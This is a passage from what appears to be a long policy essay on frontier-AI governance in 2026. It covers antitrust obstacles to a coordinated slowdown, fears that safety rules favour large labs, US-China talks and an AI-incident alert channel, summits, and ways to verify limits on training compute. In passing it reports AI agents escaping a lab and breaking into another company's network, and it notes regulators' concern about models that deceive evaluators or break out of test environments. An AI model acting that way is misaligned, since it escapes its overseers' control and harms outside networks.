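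An agreement among developers to slow down faces a harder obstacle in the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, and the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Court refused to consider this defence, because antitrust law treats competition as good and does not let an industry argue that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

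In November an antitrust expert applied the case to AI in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of anonymous answers from the business lobby's panel. The expert thought that the decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and that agencies have no expertise in doing so. The expert also warned that if agencies accepted safety as an excuse, other industries would cite their own social goals. The developers' best reply is that some safety agreements benefit competition. Buyers cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, so a common test lets companies compete on safety as well as price. This is a good defence of common tests, but it hardly justifies an agreement to release nothing.

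### The request for an exemption

Amodei asked for help with this on 12 September, in the essay that called for a slowdown. He said that a limited antitrust exemption would let AI companies work together more closely on safety. The response from antitrust officials was mostly cool:

- Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the companies from competitors.
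- Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust at the Department of Justice, offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that on 17 September he said nobody had asked for one, and that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 statement.
- Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's post under President Biden, said that legitimate work on safety and security needed no exemption, because the law did not prohibit it.
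- Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that existing laws already covered dangerous products and contained no exemption for AI.

Kanter is right that companies can already share threats and test together. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller), a lawyer at the firm V&E likewise argues that existing law offers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But these arguments partly answer a different question from the one the companies care about most. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than permission to share information.

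Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an antitrust exemption but favoured guidance. One suggested that the Department of Justice respond quickly to companies' requests for business review letters, in which it states whether it intends to sue over a planned joint project. Such letters would suit the Standards Authority, which could ask about its rules before adopting them. The department and the FTC are rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000.

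But guidance cannot prevent private lawsuits. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, citing Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' public endorsements. They accept that AI may be dangerous but say the agreement is unlawful. Endorsing someone's essay is weak evidence of an agreement, particularly as no joint slowdown followed. But successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so a company's lawyers have good reason to keep it out of serious talks on pacing.

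Either company could still slow down alone, and a law ordering all of them to wait would make an agreement unnecessary. Competitors are also generally free to lobby together for such a law. The antitrust objection therefore applies much less to a slowdown that a legislature imposes than to one the companies arrange among themselves.

### Whether the rules favour those who write them

Ferguson's remark about moats expresses the most common suspicion of industry rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, was blunter on 13 September, when he accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI needs guardrails, and that "The dispute is over who writes them". Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook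 private* (2026) reports that smaller laboratories had already complained in August about being left out, when the White House worked on its approach to frontier models with the leading companies and kept the rulebook private.

The charge rests on the fact that a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small company's sales. If testing and auditing a frontier model cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.05% of sales for a company that sells $20 billion a year, and 20% for one that sells $50 million. The expense might force the small company out of the market, but not the large one.

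Developers of open-weight models have a further problem, because some rules assume that the developer keeps control of the model. The accord requires monitoring during deployment, but a company that has published its weights cannot monitor how others use them or withdraw the model after an accident. This problem also affects large companies such as Meta, which signed the accord and has released many open-weight models.

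Safety rules have protected established companies from competitors before. In 1980, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep a plastic rival out of the national fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to their conduct. The steel makers did not have to invent a safety argument, because there were real questions about how plastic behaves in a fire.

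One reply is that rules for frontier models need not reach small companies. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a startup that builds an app on someone else's model has none of them. This reply is weaker for a company such as Cohere, which may grow large enough to be covered, or for a new laboratory that builds a very capable model cheaply. Such a laboratory could be as dangerous as a large one, so exempting it would protect competition but weaken safety.

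The critics also have interests. Cohere's safety framework came last in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, so the company has more to lose than most from stricter rules. Its criticism may still be right. A rule can be necessary for safety and also benefit the companies that proposed it. The motives of either side do not show whether a particular test is worth its cost.

So far, the rules the large companies have written look too lenient rather than too strict. The accord contains no threshold that a small competitor would fail. It mostly requires staff, auditors and board committees, which the signatories can easily afford and which would not stop them from releasing anything. The Cato Institute's main concern is that the four layers, which the signatories agreed on without smaller companies, may become the legal standard for everyone.

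The Standards Authority could reduce the problem with fees that rise with revenue, shared testing facilities, seats for smaller and open-weight developers, and a right of appeal to someone outside the industry. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts argued that the government should regulate AI in advance instead of relying on an industry body, because the major developers have already shown that they lack the incentives to keep AI safe.

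## States that want different things

A legislature can bind the developers in its own territory, but a protocol for all frontier developers needs an agreement between governments, especially those of the United States and China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. All other countries share the remaining tenth, and their governments can write rules but have few frontier developers to apply them to.

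### What each side wants and fears

The Trump administration wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", and he argues that regulation would help China take the lead, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A serious argument for this position is that if both countries signed a protocol and only American companies followed it, the United States would lose its lead and Chinese companies would still build the dangerous models. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) adds that the American government gains little by accepting international limits because it can regulate its own industry whenever it chooses.

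The administration also fears theft. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless.

China's leaders say that AI must always stay under human control, but they object to safety measures that would hold China back. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Some of this is rhetoric, but Amodei's proposal also included measures to preserve the American lead, such as a block on chip sales to China. Poe Zhao, who analyses Chinese technology companies, told The Indian Express that Beijing was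 likely to consider both the safety benefits and the competitive consequences of such a proposal.

China also has cheap open-weight models to protect, since its developers compete largely through them. A rule that required developers to monitor their models after release, or withdraw them after an accident, would hit open-weight models hardest. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes.

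The United States and China could both believe the danger is real and still disagree about how to slow down. If both stopped training stronger models on the same day, the United States would keep its lead for as long as the pause lasted. If they instead agreed on a ceiling, such as the limit on perplexity that Pachocki proposed, American developers would reach it first and have to wait while Chinese developers caught up. China therefore has a reason to refuse a pause, and the United States has a reason to refuse a ceiling. Either could offer the other something to make up the difference, but the obvious thing for the United States to offer is more chips, which it does not want to sell.

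The European Union, by contrast, has few frontier developers to slow down. At a UN meeting in July, its representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, endorsed pacing in September, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Common rules would also help European companies, which already face strict ones at home. But Europe relies on American models and chips, and Wilkinson and colleagues attribute its recent shift from safety towards competitiveness partly to fear of an American backlash. In June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that wants to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths.

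Most governments have no frontier developer, and many of them worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN collected before the July meeting, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

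Hugging Face's experience in July gives this worry some support. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that when his staff tried to use closed American models to defend the company, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open model from China. A poorer country under attack might have the same trouble and fewer engineers to work around it.

Richer countries without leading developers have similar fears. In November 2025 Bengio and others urged mid-sized economies to build advanced AI together. They warned that countries without their own models, or the hardware to train them, would have to choose "between dependence and weakness", according to Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). Such countries still have a reason to want an agreement. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong,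 wrote that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments first tried to reconcile these aims at a series of summits.

| Summit | Main subject | Who endorsed the main government text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier models | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
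| Seoul, May 2024 | Risk thresholds and company commitments | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Adoption, openness and sustainability | 58 countries, including China and India; the US and Britain declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and access to AI | More than 80 countries, including the US and China |

The summit series came closest to a shared protocol in Seoul, where governments and companies agreed that the next summit, in Paris, would define the levels of risk that call for an international response, according to TVC News. The Paris summit defined none. Its French hosts had replaced "safety" with "action" in the title, which *France’s AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes to mean adoption. The declaration called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"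 (DW, 2025), which any government could have agreed with without changing a law.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the international AI declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security. A stronger text might have won over Britain but would have put off the United States even more.

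The United States signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, which promised work on thresholds, but China did not. China signed the Paris statement, which made no such promise, and the United States did not. Both endorsed the declaration in New Delhi, where the hosts had renamed the event the AI Impact Summit and the commitments were voluntary. Over four summits, the number of signatories grew while the agenda moved away from the limits that a protocol would need.

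### What the two powers require of their own developers

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but mostly when a company offers it as a service. Its Interim Measures for Generative AI Services apply to companies that serve the public in mainland China. Some services need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before launch. After launch, companies have duties on content, user protection and labelling AI-generated material. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms.

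China addresses loss of control in a separate text, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national cybersecurity standards committee known as TC260. The framework covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, dangers that also worry American laboratories. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is only guidance. Zhao points out that neither the framework nor the binding rules give an independent evaluator a continuing right of access to a model in training, which Amodei has proposed for American laboratories. TC260 also issued a non-mandatory practice guide on deploying AI agents securely in July, and in September it began consulting on another, also non-mandatory, about developing them.

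The US federal government relies on voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June set up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models" and invited their developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that it does not directly mention testing, and that the only stated purpose of the 30 days is to identify covered models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American AI safety institute, has separate agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Nobody has said whether the two arrangements will be connected.

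A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public may need an assessment and a filing before launch in China, while no federal rule in the United States requires either. China's binding rules would probably not apply to a model used only inside a company's own laboratory, as in OpenAI's July hacking test, because nobody is offering a service. The American order is voluntary, so California's requirement to send the state summaries of internal risks is about the strictest duty on such models in either country. Both systems are therefore weakest during internal use, when several recent accidents happened.

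Another gap in the Chinese approach concerns open-weight models. Zhao says that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public, so a developer that only publishes the weights may escape the binding duties.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no second round followed. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not formalise it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, still told CNBC that month that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing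 Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

The July incident came between that meeting and the next one. On 20 September, after talks in New York with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Within two days, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that he and Xi had agreed to create the channel. The administration had been privately negotiating a small international rule while it publicly refused such rules.

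On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be new, because Chinese institutions are outside the network of AI safety institutes that has run the joint tests so far.

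Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). On his return, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody had said what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

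Bessent gave one specific result, an understanding on military AI, but described it in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a commander launches an attack and AI then chooses the individual targets, that complies with the second version but probably breaks the first. Military lawyers would need a written text to know which rule to follow.

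The alert channel has the same problem. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements had not explained what counts as a serious incident, who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The threshold is the hardest of these to settle. When OpenAI's agents escaped, they broke into Hugging Face but, as far as anyone has reported, touched no Chinese network. Under a rule limited to threats against national security, the American government might not have had to warn Beijing. A rule covering every escape would have required a warning for that one and for those at Anthropic, Google and Meta. But each alert would show the other side how capable American models had become. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such information usually makes rivals take more risks.

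The channel also depends on companies, because they will usually know about an accident before any government does, and officials in Washington cannot pass on a warning until they receive one. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was the missing element. Companies can themselves be slow to notice a problem, as OpenAI was with the July intrusion.

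Finally, the two sides would have to agree on what a warning means. A Chinese official who learns that stray American AI agents are inside a power company's network will want to know whether anyone sent them, whether their developer can stop them, and whether Washington would object if China shut them down by force. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks that named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures would help answer these questions in the first hours. He adds that the two governments could set these up before they trust each other, as long as they accept that they share a vulnerability. Direct lines between the two governments have a poor record, though. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

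The United States has kept its chip restrictions separate from all of this. In September, Xi made loosening them one of his main requests. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department instead restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under licence. Trump said afterwards that he would accept selling China no chips at all, but that China would then make its own.

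Bessent insists that competition does not affect the military understanding. Countries can, in principle, separate the two. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while Western countries restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc. The treaties did not limit those computers, though. Chips largely determine how fast each country can build stronger models, so it would be hard to leave them out of any agreement on the pace of AI development. An alert channel does not need to cover chips, which may be why the talks started there.

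### Agreements without the two powers

Some governments have called for international coordination without waiting for the United States and China. On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries and von der Leyen issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

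That institution would cover more of a shared protocol than anything governments have set up so far, but the leaders left its difficult parts open. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they specified no thresholds and created no agency. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. In October some 400 scientists signed a letter also calling for an international body.

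President Macron of France then gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in person and by video, on 9 November. The resulting Paris Call is more practical. Its signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). That phrase covers the stage at which the July incident happened. The signatories also committed to sharing information and to early warning systems, but left open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

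The Dutch government lists nine signatory countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. (Early press reports counted six.) Only five had also signed the September statement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. Bessent took part in the discussion without signing. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, called the text too weak. The criticism is fair, since the signatories set no shared limit on risk and no penalty. Even so, a common reporting format might later let governments compare Anthropic's evaluations with OpenAI's, which is difficult now.

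The UN's strength, by contrast, is that nearly every state belongs to it. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and all 193 members had a seat alongside companies and researchers. Participants heard from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from every UN region and whose co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report says policymakers need evidence, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

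This restraint probably makes the panel's findings easier for rival governments to accept, but it also leaves decisions to the Dialogue, which has little power to make them. The United States sent only working-level officials, who stressed adoption and growth. The UN has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Some participants in a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised saw the Geneva session as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

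The two powers are meanwhile building groups of their own. In July, 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host in Shanghai. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI, the top priority for many of their governments. The American-led Pax Silica has 24 signatories and focuses on supply chains. Neither group has adopted rules that would limit frontier developers. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands signed the September statement and also belong to Pax Silica.

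Britain hopes to bring everyone back together through the G20, the group of large economies that includes both powers. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and wants to agree a "Manchester Compact", under which AI would stay under human control, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) promises that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December. The G20 works by consensus, so either power could still weaken the text.

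### Whether agreement needs a disaster

Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March that none of these efforts was likely to produce binding rules until a crisis made inaction too damaging. Their examples include a financial collapse caused by AI failures, a serious misuse of autonomous weapons, and the loss of control of an AI system. Such an event, they argue, would shorten the time for decisions, weaken the governments and companies that block change, and make cooperation look like the solution. They point to Chernobyl, after which states agreed on nuclear safety norms, and to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks.

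They do not claim that a crisis reliably produces good rules, since the response to COVID-19 was disjointed. They think countries respond best when the institutions and expertise already exist, so they want governments to draft treaties in advance with agreed "red lines", give AI safety institutes formal powers in an emergency, and set up back channels between rivals.

The July incident tested this thesis on a small scale, with mixed results. In May the United States and China had discussed a dialogue without formalising it, and in June the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, left the G7's own reporting framework for AI developers out of their texts. By the end of November there was a US–China dialogue, an agreed alert channel, a White House accord, a joint statement from 20 countries and the Paris Call. An accident can clearly speed up cooperation, but all of these measures are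 voluntary or still undefined.

Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that the accident was too mild, since nobody died and the damage was limited. This may be right, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, because any crisis that led to no treaty can be called too mild. Crises can also drive rivals apart. If American AI agents shut down Chinese hospitals, Beijing might suspect an attack, and a government preparing to retaliate is poorly placed to negotiate a treaty. And if the crisis is a real loss of control, there may be no time to write the rules.

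The opposite view is that the powers already agree on what matters most. The GCSP article, an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, names four dangers that recur in different countries' policies: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It also finds agreement on remedies, since South Korea, China and a bill in the US Congress all use a computing threshold near 10²⁶ operations. The article calls testing before release the strongest point of agreement, and notes that California, New York and China all want developers to report serious incidents. On this view, states should start with narrow, practical measures, as they did in civil aviation, and build from there.

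There is good evidence that China and the United States agree about the dangers. TC260's warnings about models that deceive their testers resemble those from American laboratories, and Bessent has said the two countries need to discuss uncontrollable agents and non-state attackers.

There is much less agreement on remedies. China's threshold is part of guidance, the congressional bill is a draft, and the American order that the GCSP article treats as a template for testing provides only for voluntary access. The threshold may also be the wrong one, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below it.

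The two theses conflict less than they seem to. Shared fears can explain why Washington and Beijing agreed to an alert channel, which is a small concession for each. Wilkinson and colleagues better explain why neither has accepted a limit on its own developers, which would be a major concession. The channel will be a better test of the convergence view once the two governments write down what triggers an alert and who must answer it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

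## Checking compliance between rivals

The alert channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September commits them to little, so neither loses much if the other neglects it. But a country that kept to a limit on training while its rival secretly broke it would fall behind, like the developer in the earlier example who tests fully and earns nothing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this worry has mattered in arms control. Governments spent decades negotiating a ban on chemical weapons because they would not sign one until they could check compliance. They accepted a ban on biological weapons without a system of checks, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The United States and China both treat AI as vital to their power, so a limit on it would probably need checks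 more like those for chemical weapons.

Suppose the two countries start with a modest agreement to notify each other 30 days before anyone on their territory begins training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure in California's law. Scher and Thiergart (2025) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that negotiators would ideally restrict models that nobody could show to be safe, but would use computing as a stand-in because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough. Belfield (2024) proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that companies give similar notice to their own governments, with audits of data centres to follow later.

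To rely on these notices, each government would need to know that its rival carried out the notified training as described, did no other large training at its known data centres, and had no secret ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way. It points out that a cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so a system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part.

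### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could tell missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that trained experts can repeat such measurements independently, and that AI has no equivalent.

A missile's owner can destroy it in front of witnesses, but deleting one copy of an AI model doesn't prove that no others exist. A visit to a data centre can show how much computing it could do but not necessarily what it is used for, because the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. A developer can also spread one training run over several data centres, as Google has done. The best evidence of what a developer did is the model itself, with its code and training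 data, but these are also what a rival would most like to steal.

Most proposals for checking AI begin by counting chips, because chips are physical and few companies can make the best ones. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each of the goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

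### Finding the chips

Sales records and shipping documents show who bought which chips. If they are complete, they limit how much training a country could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite research by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but roughly a million, which is still far more than one training run above the threshold needs.

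People can forge documents and smuggle chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months before US prosecutors broke it up. At $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest two ways to check the records:

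- An inspector picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips are in another country would struggle to get them back in time.
- A server at a known location sends a message to a chip, which replies using a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away.

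Nobody yet uses the first method for export controls. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing the second, and running the servers might cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The second method does not work until someone plugs the chip in. Its time limits have to allow for slow connections, so a smuggler with a fast private line could make a chip seem closer than it is. Both methods were designed to enforce American export controls. A treaty would need China to accept them too, including for chips that Chinese companies design.

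### Inspecting known sites and finding secret ones

Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare the chips there with the records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as possible now but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Because there are millions of chips in the world, inspectors could check them all once and then only random samples.

Inspectors could also be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers, with real-looking labels and serial numbers, to stand in for machines that had already left. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs.

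The harder problem is that inspectors can only visit places they know about. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on visits to individual nuclear facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre using more than 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites of different sizes with a rough calculation of how long each would take to break the rule, assuming an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

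| H100 chips, or equivalent | What an observer might notice | Time to do 10²⁶ operations | Time to do 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, but not impossible | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | 290 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 290 days |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 8 years |

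A site small enough to escape satellites would need most of a year to exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which would give the other methods that long to find it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip limit for such sites comes from a single study, and that a government might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records could help identify data centres, which use a lot of power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States alone. The method also requires electricity companies to cooperate, and a government that wanted to cheat could order its own companies to refuse.

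### Finding out what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can measure power use inside the data centre, with sensors on each chip or rack of servers. If a developer's declared training should have taken only 60% of the electricity its chips used, the developer has to explain the rest. This would help to detect secret training at known sites. A developer could cheat by exaggerating the power its declared work needs, or by keeping the secret work within the margin of error. With a 5% margin, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, and ten such sites could together do 10²⁶ hidden operations in about 58 days. Baker and colleagues say that the method has unsolved technical problems, and that precise measurements could require millions of sensors.

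Security features built into chips could reveal much more. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software, and that software could make the chip keep a signed record of the code and data it used. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. Leading chips already have versions of these features, but Baker and colleagues do not think the current ones would withstand a determined state. In 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions. The countries would also have to trust the companies that made the chips, and Harack and colleagues say nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion.

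Inspectors can also use cryptography to check a declared training run. A developer can calculate a short code, or fingerprint, from a file. The fingerprint does not reveal the file's contents, but it will no longer match if anyone changes the file. The developer hands over, at regular intervals, fingerprints of its code, its data and the partly trained model. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat that part of the training on a computer they trust, and see whether they get about the same result. If the developer has faked 5% of the intervals, checking 60 intervals at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake.

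A developer might fabricate results that pass the check without doing the training, and researchers have no complete defence against this. It could also fingerprint only the runs it wants to declare. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that both sides would trust, placed where a data centre connects to the outside world. The device would record all traffic in and out, so that inspectors could later compare it with the developer's account. The design is still only an outline. Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that equipment separate from the chips might take only months to build and install if governments made a serious effort, but they left open the cost of using it everywhere.

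### Employees and spies

These technical checks are harder to defeat if many people would have to keep the cheating secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on an earlier Gemini model lists 1,254. Inspectors could interview such people, and a treaty could let them report violations in confidence and reward them for doing so. Either method could uncover any kind of cheating, including a secret data centre, and governments could start soon because neither needs new technology.

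A government could evade checks that rely on employees reporting violations by using a small, loyal team and keeping it away from the inspectors. Reporting may also be far more dangerous in one country than in the other. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that a government cannot easily silence them. They also expect these checks to become less effective as AI takes over more of the work and developers need fewer people.

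Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. Until 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union checked their nuclear arms treaties this way, largely from satellites, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Spies and hackers might similarly learn of a secret data centre from a builder or an intercepted message. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its source, which makes it hard to persuade other countries that a violation took place. Harack and colleagues think intelligence can support other checks but cannot by itself show what a rival's computers are doing.

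### Checking without learning secrets

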